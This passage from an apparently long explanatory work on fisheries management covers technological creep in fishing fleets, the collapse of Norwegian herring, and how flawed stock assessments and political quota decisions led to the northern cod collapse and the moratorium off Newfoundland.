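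The result held in most of McWhinnie's checks. When she compared each stock only with itself at the two dates, however, the link was no longer statistically clear, perhaps because the number of countries sharing a stock changes little in eight years. Stocks also caught on the high seas, where anyone may fish, were in better condition than the rest, the opposite of what the theory predicts. She suggests that distance from shore and long migrations may partly protect those fish.

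Salenius (2021), in *Essays on International Fisheries Management*, repeated the exercise with 1,292 shared stocks from 1980 to 2014, this time counting the countries that actually fished each one. When the number of countries fishing a stock rose to about 2.7 times its previous level, the stock was 15 per cent more likely to be overexploited and 12 per cent more likely to have collapsed. He judged the condition of these stocks from their catches, which can fall for reasons other than a stock's decline. But in a set of 142 stocks with proper biomass estimates, a higher number of countries was also associated with lower biomass.

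Among stocks managed by regional fisheries organisations, through which governments negotiate shared limits, Salenius found no clear link between the number of countries fishing a stock and its condition. Those organisations may have reduced the harm from sharing. However, he notes that many countries probably fish most of these stocks, so there may have been too little variation to detect a link.

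## Factory trawlers, sonar and rising fishing power, 1954 to the present

In 1954 the British trawler *Fairtry* began fishing off Newfoundland. It belonged to Christian Salvesen of Leith, a whaling company, and had a stern ramp like the ones whaling factory ships used to haul up carcasses. Older trawlers hauled their nets over the side and had to go home before the fish spoiled on ice. The *Fairtry* pulled its net up the ramp, and its crew filleted and froze the fish below deck, so it could stay out for weeks longer. The Soviet Union soon ordered a fleet of similar ships.

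The economists' models treat catchability, q, as fixed, or let it double once. In practice it creeps upwards, and for several reasons. Eigaard (2010), in *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries*, splits the catch of a fishing trip into three terms:

catch = vessel's catchability × density of fish × share of the trip spent fishing

Density here means the density of fish where the skipper chooses to fish. A regulator who counts only boats or days measures none of these terms, so an improvement in any of them appears as a higher q in the simple equation, catch = qEB.

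| Advance | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stern factory trawler | Hauls over the stern and freezes fish aboard | More of the year spent fishing |
| Power block | A powered pulley hauls in the seine net | Bigger nets and more hauls with fewer men |
| Echo sounder and sonar | Sound locates fish below the boat or around it | Less searching, denser schools |
| Satellite navigation | The boat can return to an exact spot | Denser fish, fewer nets lost on wrecks |
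| Drifting buoys | Each reports its position and the fish beneath it | Very little searching |

### The Norwegian herring

Norwegian spring-spawning herring was potentially the largest fish stock in the North Atlantic. It may have reached 15 million tonnes before fishing, according to *Variation in migration and abundance of Norwegian spring spawning herring* (Dragesund, Johannessen and Ulltang, 1997). The adults spawned along the Norwegian coast in late winter and crossed the Norwegian Sea to feed. Norwegians caught them near the coast in winter, and Norwegian, Icelandic and Soviet boats fished for them offshore in summer and autumn. Many of these boats used purse seines, walls of netting that a crew sets around a school and draws closed at the bottom.

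In the late 1950s, crews got better seining equipment and better acoustic instruments for finding schools, so they could work far out in the Norwegian Sea and fish until November. The adult herring stock fell from 10 million tonnes in 1950 to almost nothing by 1968–70, while fishing mortality, F, rose from about 0.1 to between 1.0 and 1.5. An F of 1.5 removes about 78 per cent of the fish in a year. Hannesson (2022), in *Stock crash and recovery*, estimates that the stock could not have withstood an F above 0.22 for long.

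The herring catch fell from a record 2 million tonnes in 1966 to 20,000 in 1971, according to *The Collapse of the Atlanto-Scandian Herring Fishery*. Engelhard and Heino, in *Maturity Changes in Norwegian Spring-spawning Herring*, put the stock's lowest point at 2,000 tonnes, in 1972.

Economists have tried to work out which machine did the most damage to Norway's winter herring. In *The Norwegian winter herring fishery* (2008), Rögnvaldur Hannesson used data from the early twentieth century to 1971 to estimate how the winter catch depended on fishing effort, the stock and each new device. The power block raised productivity most, followed by echo sounders and by engines in the small boats that helped to set the nets. In a later paper with the same title, Daniel Gordon and Hannesson (2015) concluded that the power block was the main factor in the stock's demise.

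Technology was not the only cause. By 1960 the stock had fallen to almost half its 1950 size, before the new equipment could have had most of its effect. Norwegian boats were also catching huge numbers of young herring along the coast. Dragesund and his co-authors consider this the main reason so few fish joined the adult stock between 1950 and 1970. *Stock size fluctuations and rate of exploitation* reports that the herring born in 1961 were the last to survive this fishery in any quantity. Lorentzen and Hannesson, in *The Collapse of the Norwegian Herring* (2004), add that the ocean climate changed at about the same time and that no international body could limit the catch to what the stock could bear.

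### Schools and the last fish

Herring swim in schools that stay dense even when the stock shrinks. A crew with sonar can find one of the remaining schools and fill its net much as before. Ulltang showed in 1976 that a purse-seine fleet of constant size may therefore take a constant catch, rather than the constant share of the stock that the simple equation predicts.

In the example fishery, 200 boats land 500 tonnes each from a stock of 500,000 tonnes, and F is 0.2. Suppose a few bad years halve the stock. Under the simple equation, each boat would then land 250 tonnes and the stock would recover. If each boat still lands 500 tonnes, F doubles to 0.4. The fleet takes 100,000 tonnes a year from a stock that grows by only 75,000, and F keeps rising as the fish decline. The official who fixed the catch at 130,000 tonnes had the same problem, but here it arises without anyone fixing the catch.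 As with the passenger pigeons, the last fish are cheap to find, so boats do not leave in time.

The evidence for this from the winter fishery is mixed. Hannesson found in a 2008 paper that the catch per unit of effort was not very sensitive to the size of the stock, which fits Ulltang's argument. But sonar and the power block seemed to make it more sensitive, and by Ulltang's argument they should have made it less sensitive. Gordon and Hannesson found an unexpectedly strong effect of stock size in the 1950s, and they think the fleet's growing range could have produced it.

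### From hunting dog to guard dog

Norway's leading herring scientist, Finn Devold, was an expert at locating schools and was very popular with fishermen. In 1964 he said, "The fishery regulates itself." *Fisheries’ collapse and the making of a global event, 1950s–1970s* (Ferguson-Cradler, 2018) describes how his research institute had been allied with the fishing industry for about a century. If the institute's principal was the fisherman looking for herring that winter, Devold served him loyally and well.

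An international group of scientists met without Devold in April 1969, when catches were already falling sharply. It advised only that boats should probably avoid fishing any harder, and that "some reduction of fishing might be considered". Norway banned fishing for the adults in 1972. Even then, most scientists thought fishing could not be the sole cause of the decline, and the institute's staff changed their minds only in the late 1970s. By then a younger generation ran the institute, and the historian Vera Schwach describes its priority as having shifted from helping to find fish to protecting them.

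The government was also slow to cut back. Bertheussen (2021), in *The role of path–dependent institutions during the collapse and rebuilding of a fishery*, finds that the government's first responses made matters worse. It subsidised a fleet too large for the remaining fish and let boats keep catching young herring to protect fishermen's incomes. The bigger boats could also switch to mackerel and capelin.

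The herring took about twenty years to recover. The first large generation since the collapse was born in 1983, and when it matured the spawning stock rose from 1.2 million tonnes in 1987 to about 4 million in 1988. Dragesund and his co-authors warned in 1997 that the stock could collapse again unless countries agreed on low catch limits. It was overfished again from 2017 to 2022, according to the Institute of Marine Research's *Herring suffered collective memory loss and forgot about their spawning ground*. In 2021 the herring abruptly moved their main spawning from Møre to Lofoten, probably because too few old fish were left for young fish to follow.

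### Cod at Lofoten

Cod also spawn around the Lofoten islands each winter, and people have fished for them there for more than a thousand years. Hannesson, Salvanes and Squires (2008), in *Technological change and the Tragedy of the Commons*, studied this fishery from 1860 to 1988. An 1857 law had opened it to everyone, and the government set no overall catch limit until 1989. Over the study period, fishermen replaced small open boats with decked ones and adopted engines, net winches and synthetic nets.

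To measure technical progress, they estimated an equation of this form:

catch = A × L^0.65 × N^0.35 × S^b

L is the number of fishermen, N the number of boats and S the weight of spawning cod. A covers everything else, mainly technology. The stock figures begin in 1900, and from then on A grew by about 2 per cent a year for gill nets and long lines and slightly less for hand lines. By the 1980s a gill-net crew was more than five times as productive as one in the early 1900s, after allowing for changes in the stock.

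Catch per man hardly rose for about a century, then began to rise strongly in the mid-1960s. A decline in the stock cancelled some of the technical progress, most visibly for boats using Danish seines, a type of encircling net introduced in 1959. Their technology improved by about 2 per cent a year, but the stock had halved by 1988 and their catch per man showed little trend.

The equation also shows that catches reflect the stock poorly. For gill nets, b is about 0.36, so halving the stock reduces the catch by only 22 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for long lines.

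Lofoten's fishermen had a long history of resisting powerful gear. In 1744 they petitioned the king of Denmark and Norway, who told the regional governor to allow only hand lines. They lost that fight, but in the 1890s they got seines banned. Purse seines arrived on a large scale in 1950, and the government outlawed them there in 1958, just as herring crews elsewhere were getting better ones. The opponents mainly wanted to protect their livelihoods and their space on the fishing grounds, but they bargained well, and their success limited how much a boat could catch.

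The evidence from Lofoten does not show that open access and better technology did no harm there. The fishery lasts about three months a year and takes only mature cod. After 1950 it seldom accounted for more than a tenth of the total catch from the stock, because offshore fleets took most of the fish, many of them young. By then the Lofoten boats probably could not have destroyed the stock on their own, whatever equipment they carried.

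### Two or three per cent a year

Biologists call the gradual rise in a vessel's catching power technological creep. They usually estimate it by comparing the catches of boats with and without a device, or by tracking catch rates over time and allowing for changes in the stock. In 2019, Daniel Pauly and Deng Palomares of the University of British Columbia combined more than 50 such studies and calculated an average of about 2 per cent a year. A 2014 review covering electronics, gear, engines, deck equipment and catch handling put the average at 3.2 per cent.

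These small rates matter because they compound. Catching power doubles in ln 2 divided by ln(1 + g) years, where g is the yearly growth rate, which gives 35 years at 2 per cent and 22 years at 3.2 per cent. A fleet that keeps the same number of boats for 15 years gains 35 per cent in catching power at the lower rate and 60 per cent at the higher one.

If the 200 boats in the example improve by 3.2 per cent a year, F rises from 0.20 to 0.32 in 15 years. If it stayed there, the stock would settle at about 200,000 tonnes instead of 500,000. After 22 years F reaches 0.4, which the stock cannot survive. To hold F at 0.20, a regulator would have to cut the fleet to 125 boats within the first 15 years.

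Neither average holds for every fleet and period. Measured creep will be faster in a short study of a fleet that has just bought sonar than in a study that runs for decades, and researchers may prefer to study fleets where something has changed. The Lofoten figures cover most of a century and are close to the lower estimate.

### Why limits on boats and days leak

Eigaard's thesis draws on interviews with the skippers of about a tenth of Denmark's gill-netters and bottom trawlers. Their most common reason for changing a boat was to catch more fish, and many also wanted to spend more of each trip fishing. Others invested in safety, comfort or a better price for the catch. A skipper who asks for a wider net and an engineer who fits it well are doing what the owner pays them for, but they also enable the boat to catch more, which partly offsets any limit on the number of boats.

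Fishing power can still rise under such limits because regulators can restrict only what somebody measures, such as engine power, vessel size or days at sea. Many trawlers now tow two nets side by side, which sweeps about a third more seabed with the same engine. For *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, Marchal, Andersen and colleagues (2007) interviewed people in French, Danish and Basque fleets about changes to their equipment. They found that catch rates may depend substantially on details regulators do not usually record, such as the type of rope along the bottom of a trawl or the number of net drums.

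When the Faroe Islands replaced catch quotas with limits on fishing effort, owners of pair trawlers swapped old boats for modern ones of the same official capacity. The new boats towed faster and for longer, and their daily catch of saithe rose by 50 per cent. Schemes that pay owners to scrap boats have a similar weakness, because the boats that leave are often the oldest and least efficient.

Under a total allowable catch, better boats reach the limit sooner without raising it. But if scientists estimate the stock from catch rates and miss a rise in catchability (q), the limit will be too high.

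Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, simulated the world's fisheries with catchability rising by 5 per cent a year, faster than either average. Regulators in the model had to become steadily more effective just to prevent overfishing. Where regulation was weak, better technology kept profits up and steadied the catch for a while as the fish declined.

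### When everyone copies the best boat

Squires and Vestergaard (2013), in *Technical Change and The Commons*, argue that new technology can worsen the depletion of a shared stock, depending on how fast the technology changes and who holds rights to the fish. In *Rethinking the commons problem* (2018), they add that copying increases the damage. A skipper who develops a better net cannot keep the idea secret for long, so knowledge builds up across the fleet and depletion accelerates. In most industries, by contrast, the public benefits when firms copy a rival's invention, because goods get cheaper.

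The fishery may never reach the equilibrium that the standard models predict. If catchability (q) grows by 3.2 per cent a year while the cost of fishing effort (c) and the price of fish (p) stay the same, the open-access stock level, c/(pq), halves every 22 years.

Machine learning may speed up the copying. Tuna crews release rafts that fish gather under, and a buoy on each raft sends its position and echo-sounder readings by satellite. The echoes are hard to interpret, so researchers have trained models on past readings, ocean conditions and catches to estimate how much tuna is under a raft. Companies also sell forecasts of good fishing grounds based on satellite data. There is little public evidence of how much either adds to catches. The buoy data can also help scientists estimate tuna stocks.

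A company can sell the same software to a whole fleet in one season, while an experienced skipper takes decades to train. Suppose a program raises a boat's q by 10 per cent in the example fishery with 200 boats. If only one owner buys it, that boat lands about 550 tonnes a year instead of 500. If all 200 buy it, the stock settles at 450,000 tonnes and each boat lands 495, less than before anyone had the program. An owner who then gave it up would land only 450.

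## Northern cod: assessments and decisions, 1977 to 1992

Factory trawlers like the *Fairtry* made the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador international. In 1956 Newfoundland's inshore fishers landed about 172,000 tonnes, more than half of the northern cod catch. Then trawlers from West Germany, the Soviet Union, Spain, Portugal and many other countries fished the spawning grounds offshore. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, and foreign boats took more than four fifths of it. By 1974 the inshore fishers were landing only 35,000 tonnes.

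An international commission was responsible for the fish more than 12 miles from shore. It set its first quota for northern cod in 1973, at 665,500 tonnes, nearly twice what the fleets caught that year. Harris's panel judged the commission a total failure at conservation.

On 1 January 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles. In *The Northern Cod Crisis*, a briefing for Canada's parliament, Emery (1992) estimates that on average only 3 to 5 per cent of the stock was beyond that line. One government could now act much like the single owner in Gordon's and Scott's theory, although European fleets kept fishing just outside the limit.

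The government aimed for a fishing rate that biologists call F0.1. They plot the catch from each young fish that joins the stock against fishing effort, and F0.1 is the point where one more boat would add only a tenth as much catch as the first boat did. On the example stock's catch curve, that point is 180 boats. They take 99,000 tonnes a year, 1 per cent less than the maximum, and leave a tenth more fish in the sea. For northern cod, the target was a fishing mortality, F, of 0.20, which removes about 18 per cent of the catchable fish each year.

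Officials expected the cod to recover quickly. In 1978 the fisheries department projected a quota of 402,000 tonnes for 1985. The economist Gordon Munro, Clark's co-author, called his 1980 report on Newfoundland's prospects *A Promise of Abundance*. Companies borrowed heavily to build trawlers and fish plants. The quota nearly doubled, from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, but never went higher. Finlayson (1991), who interviewed the scientists and officials involved, argues in *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* that these early promises influenced how the department interpreted its data for the next decade.

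### How scientists estimated the stock

In the main method, scientists worked backwards from the catch. They measured and aged samples of landed cod to calculate how many fish of each age the boats had taken. Once nearly all the cod born in a given year had died, scientists could add up the number landed and allow for natural deaths to work out how many had been alive in each earlier year.

This method is much less reliable for the current year because most of the fish are still alive. Scientists have to assume how hard the boats are fishing now, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If boats land 230,000 tonnes, an F of 0.20 implies about 1.27 million tonnes of catchable cod, while an F of 0.40 implies only about 700,000 tonnes. The estimate for any one year improves as the fish die and enter the records, which takes about five years.

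To choose a value for the current F, scientists compared the reconstruction with two other signs of abundance, one of which was a research survey. For about a month each autumn, a government ship towed a net for half an hour at each of many sampling sites, and scientists scaled up the catch from the area swept to the whole fishing ground. The ship sampled only a tiny part of that ground, and a fisherman on television compared the survey to estimating the population of St. John's by counting the people in one house. The results also varied widely from year to year.

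The other sign was the catch rate of large commercial trawlers. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, explain that a single yearly figure for the whole fleet is appropriate only if differences in vessel, gear, area and season matter little.

Until 1989 the department gave much more weight to the trawlers' catch rates than to its own survey. Finlayson thinks it did so because the trawler data were free and plentiful, varied little, and fitted the belief that the stock was growing.

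### Why the trawlers' catch rates stayed high

Like herring, cod form dense schools, especially when they gather to spawn on a few banks that skippers know well. Finlayson describes how a trawler skipper used sonar to find a large school before putting the net in the water. If the school was very big, he radioed company headquarters, and the director of fleet operations sent other ships to join him. Finlayson compares this to mining a vein of ore. If scientists measure effort by the hours a net is in the water, the catch rate is a poor measure of how many schools are left.

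The remaining cod also bunched together. If a stock falls by half and crowds into half its former area, each square kilometre of that smaller area holds as many fish as before. Trawlers working there keep the same catch rate, while a survey of the whole ground finds half as many fish. Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019) notes that the offshore fleet kept up good catch rates while it fished a shrinking area further south. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) reports that the cod really did move south in the early 1990s, and that the shift was not just a result of trawlers fishing out the northern groups first.

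The Canadian trawlers were also new to these grounds and became more efficient as crews learned and equipment improved. Before 1977, catch-rate data had come mostly from foreign vessels, and only two years of data covered both fleets. Scientists therefore had little to compare the Canadian boats with and mistook rising efficiency for a growing stock.

Harris's panel showed how large this error could be by estimating F for 1988 several times from trawler catch rates, leaving out more of the early years each time.

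| Catch rates used | Estimated F in 1988, ages 7 to 11 |
|---|---|
| 1978–88 | 0.34 |
| 1980–88 | 0.38 |
| 1982–88 | 0.48 |
| 1985–88 | 0.57 |
| 1986–88 | 0.45 |

The department eventually settled on a fishing mortality (F) close to 0.45. With the full series, F is 0.34, which makes the stock of older cod look about a quarter larger. The estimate drops again in the last row, probably because the trawlers had become less efficient by then. The panel suggests that they became less efficient because the government had given each company its own share of the quota.

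### The warnings of 1986

Inshore fishers caught cod in fixed traps and nets when the fish came to the coast each summer to feed. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. The fishers blamed the trawlers, but government scientists thought cold water was keeping the fish away from the coast. A former member of a coalition of inshore fishers and processors later told a Canadian House of Commons committee that their warnings had been labelled anecdotal at stock assessment meetings.

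The inshore catch was also an unreliable guide, because it recovered to 113,000 tonnes in 1990, two years before the fishery closed. Fishers told Harris's panel that they were using far more gear and bigger boats to catch those fish. But nobody had kept a proper record of inshore effort, so scientists could not calculate a catch rate.

In 1986 the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association hired three biologists from Memorial University, in St. John's, to review the government's assessments. They finished in four weeks. Their report, known as the Keats report after its main author, compared old estimates of the stock with the department's later revisions of the same years:

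| Year | First estimate (tonnes) | Estimate made in 1986 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,207,000 | 735,000 |
| 1981 | 1,368,000 | 824,000 |
| 1983 | 1,553,000 | 1,097,000 |

The revised figures still seem to show the stock growing, but in each of these years it was about 30 to 40 per cent smaller than scientists had first thought. The Keats report concluded that boats had consistently caught far more than the target allowed. The department dismissed the report as superficial and written to support the inshore lobby. Jean-Jacques Maguire, who later chaired the department's scientific advisory committee, told Finlayson that the analysis was somewhat naive and that "it was easy for us to discount it."

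George Winters, a department scientist who ran a different research division in St. John's, had reached much the same view in an unpublished paper. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich describe it in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* Winters wrote of the assessment's train of thought that "quite often there are no passengers on it." He found that scientists had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied too heavily on trawler catch rates, and that inshore catches tended to be lower when the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock.

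The scientific advisory committee discussed Winters's paper in November 1986 and gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. When asked how the stock compared with 1977, it acknowledged that the survey showed a decline since 1983 while trawler catch rates showed an increase. It called this level of uncertainty "not unusual" for cod and repeated the earlier forecast of growth. When asked whether catches had met the target, it replied that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock in every year since 1977. Meeting the target would have required catches 30 to 70 per cent smaller than those it had advised, and fishing mortality (F) had been about double the target.

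The committee recommended research on inshore and offshore effort, discarded fish and possible biases in the survey. The department did not do the most important work before the next assessment. Hutchings and colleagues think one reason may have been the autumn survey of 1986, which found an extraordinary number of cod. The stock could not have grown that much in a year, but the result matched the trawlers' catch rates, and scientists included it in the 1987 assessment. Harris's panel later concluded that the survey had probably found more fish because the department had changed the survey's timing.

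*Territorialization, the Mobilization of Bias and the Collapse of the Northern Cod Stocks* calls the events of 1986 and 1987 the first organised and sustained public challenge to the department's estimates. According to the paper, the challenge failed partly because the way the department collected data hid some explanations, and partly because inshore fishers lacked influence over decisions.

### A second opinion and how the department used it

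Criticism continued, and in 1987 the fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, appointed a task group of outside scientists led by Dayton Lee Alverson, an American. The group found the same pattern of revisions in the estimates of fishing mortality (F). The department first put F for 1979 at 0.20 but had raised it to 0.50 by 1987. The department estimated F for 1986 at 0.21, while the task group calculated 0.40.

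The task group's report was worded more mildly than its figures warranted. It said the department's estimate was within the plausible range, though at the low end, and the stock was probably still growing slowly. Finlayson suggests that the members were reluctant to embarrass colleagues in a small profession.

In February 1988 the department published a magazine issue, "The Science of Cod", in which it claimed that northern cod had increased five-fold since 1976. It also said the task group had not questioned the credibility of its advice. Maguire told Finlayson that the task group had been critical, and that the magazine gave the version chosen for publicity. Bernard Brown, a press officer, said he had urged the department to admit how little it knew and ask fishermen for help.

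### The quota for 1989

In late 1988 the government kept the next year's quota at 266,000 tonnes. The scientists then ran a new assessment with a better model, two more years of data and a correction for the 1986 survey. The stock was about two thirds the size they had estimated in 1987. In January 1989 they advised that meeting the target would require limiting the catch to 125,000 tonnes.

On 8 February Siddon set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which he said would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size." Four days later he appointed Harris's panel. If 125,000 tonnes was 18 per cent of the catchable cod, 235,000 was about 34 per cent, roughly twice the target rate. The catch was higher still, about 253,000 tonnes, because foreign trawlers fished outside the 200-mile limit.

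Siddon had a practical reason not to halve the quota. Harris's panel pointed out that everyone with a fishing licence expected enough fish to make a living and every plant owner expected enough to make a profit. The federal government licensed the fishers and Newfoundland's government licensed the plants, so neither government controlled the total demand for fish.

For 1990 the scientists again advised 125,000 tonnes, as Oceans North notes, and the government allowed about 199,000. Harris's panel reported in February 1990 and called for an immediate cut in fishing mortality (F) to 0.30. The government accepted most of its recommendations but refused to cut the quota again that year because of the hardship this would cause.

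Even this panel underestimated the danger. It wrote that the recent trend did not suggest "anything drastic or threatening" had happened to the stock so far, and that the cod's survival was not immediately at risk. But it warned that few young fish were joining the stock and that catches at the current level would cause a serious decline.

### The quota for 1991

The 1991 decision passed through two committees before it reached the minister. Hutchings and colleagues trace each step.

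In 1990 the scientific advisory committee calculated three possible quotas. A catch of 100,000 tonnes would meet the target F of 0.20. A catch of 150,000 tonnes followed a rule for making large cuts gradually, which set the quota halfway between the current one and the 100,000 tonnes that would meet the target. A catch of 170,000 tonnes would mean an F of 0.40, twice the target. The committee then advised that there was no need to reduce fishing to the target rate in 1991.

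The scientists' advice went to the Atlantic Groundfish Advisory Committee, which included representatives of the fishing industry and of the federal and provincial governments. The committee did not consider the lowest figure because the scientists had said it was unnecessary. It debated whether to set the quota at 150,000 or 170,000 tonnes or leave it at about 200,000. Its members had little information about how likely the stock was to grow or shrink under each option.

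The minister chose a catch limit of 190,000 tonnes, which was 20,000 more than the scientists' highest option and implied a fishing mortality (F) of more than 0.40. The scientists had already removed the only option that met the government's target.

Boats landed only about 150,000 tonnes in 1991, or about 171,000 if Canadian patrols counted the foreign catch correctly. Inshore fishers caught roughly half their allowance.

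In February 1992 John Crosbie, by then the fisheries minister, cut that year's quota from 185,000 to 120,000 tonnes. This ended the offshore season and affected as many as 8,000 jobs, but inshore fishers could continue without a catch limit. Crosbie said, "We have been in this area before, and the fishery has recovered." A scientific panel had requested a larger cut the week before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada Slashes Cod Quota in Fishing Crisis*.

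In June an international group of scientists calculated that the target rate now allowed a catch of only 50,000 tonnes. The mature cod totalled between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. Crosbie closed the fishery on 2 July.

### Error, suppressed doubt and override

Scientific error accounts for most of the excess catch. Boats landed about 1.68 million tonnes of northern cod from 1982 to 1988. If fishing mortality was twice the target throughout, about 750,000 tonnes of that was above the target, and nearly all of this excess was within quotas that ministers and scientists believed were safe. From 1989 to 1991 boats landed 622,000 tonnes, about 270,000 more than the 350,000 tonnes obtained by adding up the lowest annual figures scientists proposed. Some of that excess was foreign fishing that Canada did not control. These estimates are rough, and they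 count a tonne of cod equally in both periods, although the later catches probably did more damage per tonne because fewer fish were left to breed.

The lowest figures may also have been too high. *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (Schrank and Roy, 2013) cites a later study by Maguire and Carl Walters, which found that even the task group's highest estimate of fishing mortality was too low. A minister who had followed the advice exactly might still have allowed too much fishing. Scientists disagree about how much cold water and other natural changes contributed to the collapse.

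In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, Shelton (2005) challenges the usual explanation of the error. He re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone and compared the result with estimates that also used trawler catch rates. The catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but he found no evidence that scientists' assumption about how catch rates vary with stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

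Shelton worked for the fisheries department's science branch, which had a reputation to defend, but his test is more direct evidence than the critics' interviews and memos. Reliance on catch rates may still have contributed to the collapse, but the test suggests that treating them better would not have saved the cod by itself. This is plausible because the 1986 survey was also misleading and ministers set quotas above the scientific advice after 1988.

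Finlayson puts more weight on how people interpreted uncertain data. When the evidence allowed several answers, the department regularly chose the most hopeful one, and he found no northern cod assessment that scientists had later revised upwards. Random errors should have led to some upward revisions, but steadily improving trawlers would also have pushed the estimates in one direction, even without wishful thinking. Finlayson's best evidence of wishful thinking is that the department preferred the trawler data to its own surveys and rejected the Keats report after its own committee had reached similar conclusions.

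Hutchings and colleagues mainly blame a system that put scientists inside a political department. Assessments gave a single agreed view of the stock, usually with no range of error, and left out dissent such as Winters's paper. The department withheld survey data from scientists who did not normally work on the assessments and ordered staff not to discuss politically sensitive matters publicly. Hutchings and colleagues do not estimate how many fish were lost as a result. Some of their clearest examples, including a written reprimand to a scientist who blamed overfishing, date from 1995, too late to have caused the collapse.

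The suppressed doubt probably mattered most between 1986 and 1988. By then the committee had found that fishing was about twice as intense as intended, but the quota stayed at about 266,000 tonnes. If the minister and the public had known how wide the range of plausible estimates was, cuts might have begun two years earlier, when the stock was larger. By 1989 the minister had a clear warning, so the excess fishing after that was mainly a political choice.

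### Whom each of them served

Offshore skippers served their companies very well. A skipper who reported a big school to headquarters gave up some of the fish to other crews but increased the company's catch. The companies also gave the department useful catch records, but they had no duty to explain why the catches were so good.

Inshore fishers mostly worked for themselves, and their association represented them. They wanted more cod to reach the coast, so they had a stronger interest than the trawler companies in protecting the stock. The department treated this interest as a reason to doubt what they said. It was less suspicious of the trawler companies' figures, although the companies had their own interest in high quotas.

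Government scientists owed the minister an honest assessment and other scientists an open account of their doubts. A former head of the department's science branch said that policy decisions were the job of "the Minister and not of public servants". By that standard, the scientific committee overstepped its role in 1990 when it advised that fishing at the target rate was unnecessary. Winters served the minister better by criticising the assessment, but the normal procedure did not pass his criticism on.

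Members of the industry committee represented boat owners, crews, plants and provinces, all of whom stood to lose money from a lower quota in 1991. None represented people who would need the cod ten years later. Representing them was the minister's job, but he also answered to a cabinet and to voters, for whom the hardship of a smaller quota would begin that year.

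## Northern cod: moratorium and reopening, 1992 to 2026

When John Crosbie closed the northern cod fishery in July 1992, the fisheries department expected the stock to recover in two years. A graph in its press release showed the weight of spawning cod growing more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. The government planned its income support for fishers and plant workers around the same two years.

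Hutchings and colleagues identified the assumptions behind the graph. The forecasters had multiplied the estimated number of cod of each age by an average weight, and had assumed that fish would die only of natural causes, at a low, constant rate. This implied a growth rate, r, of between 0.80 and 1.10, so the stock would more than double every year. Published estimates based on data available in 1992 put r between 0.09 and 0.17. At those rates, a sixfold increase would take ten to twenty years. Only three of twenty North Atlantic cod stocks could grow as fast as the department forecast, and their fish mature at two or three years old, compared with six or seven for northern cod.

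The department's own scientists objected to the forecast. *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (Hutchings, 2022) repeats an account by Scott Campbell, who ran the department's northern cod research programme, of a meeting in Ottawa before the closure. Scientists there strongly criticised the projections, which nobody had reviewed. Officials replied that it was too late to change them because the minister already had the graph in his briefing papers. A possible defence, Hutchings notes, is that ministers might have refused to fund income support for a longer closure. If so, the forecast helped secure income support for the people who lost their jobs, but it also misled them about when they could go back to work.

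### What killed the cod

The 1992 press release blamed the collapse mainly on "ecological factors". The department's scientific committee pointed to cold water and heavy ice in 1991, but admitted that it had not measured their effect. Hutchings and Ransom Myers tested this explanation in 1994 and concluded that overfishing was the main cause. The surface water off St. John's had been unusually cold in 1991, but the water from 50 metres down to near the bottom had not. Cod had also survived longer cold periods in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Hutchings also cites a 2021 study by Schijns and colleagues to support this last point.

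The department discouraged its staff from attributing the collapse to overfishing. In August 1995 one of its scientists in Newfoundland told The Globe and Mail that the environment and seals had nothing to do with the collapse, and added, "It is simply overfishing." Published research, including some of his own, supported him. Two weeks later the department gave him a written reprimand for contradicting its latest report on the stocks. About half of that report's overview covered environmental explanations, and the report omitted nearly all the evidence for overfishing. The same year, officials cut a sentence from a report on cod in the Gulf of St. Lawrence after a senior official in Ottawa questioned it. The sentence had described seals and environmental conditions as unlikely explanations for the deaths of fish there.

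In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model, natural deaths still account for most of the final collapse. The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) reports that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, a rate that would kill about 92 per cent of the fish in a year. Capelin, the small fish that cod prefer to eat, collapsed in 1991, and the cod became thinner, which suggests that many were starving.

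Carruthers (2024), speaking for the Newfoundland fishers' union, told a parliamentary committee that the loss of capelin explains only a small part of this surge. The model classes all deaths as either fishing or natural, so it counts any unaccounted-for catch as natural deaths. She also cited research showing that catch rates fell first for inshore nets, then for nets further out, and finally for trawlers, as one would expect if fishing were depleting the stock.

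Unreported catches cannot easily explain cod deaths in 1993 and 1994, when the fishery was closed. But if crews had already taken many more fish than they reported, there may have been fewer cod left in 1991 than in the fisheries department's model, and so fewer deaths to explain. Even in that model, fishing killed more cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. Overfishing therefore probably made the stock small and vulnerable, though scientists still disagree about how much hunger and cold contributed to the final decline.

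Why the cod disappeared affects how we judge the people involved. If quotas were too high, better assessments or firmer ministers could have saved the stock. If crews caught the missing fish without reporting them, they misled the regulator, and more honest crews would have helped. If most of the cod starved, neither change would have prevented a steep fall, although lighter fishing would have left more survivors. When 92 per cent of a stock dies in a year, 400,000 tonnes shrinks to about 33,000, and 800,000 tonnes to about 66,000.

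### A new model and a lower limit

The two-year closure became indefinite in 1994. Small inshore fisheries continued in most years, and from 2016 to 2023 boats reported catching about 9,000 to 13,000 tonnes a year. The stock reached its lowest point in 1995, grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, and then stopped growing.

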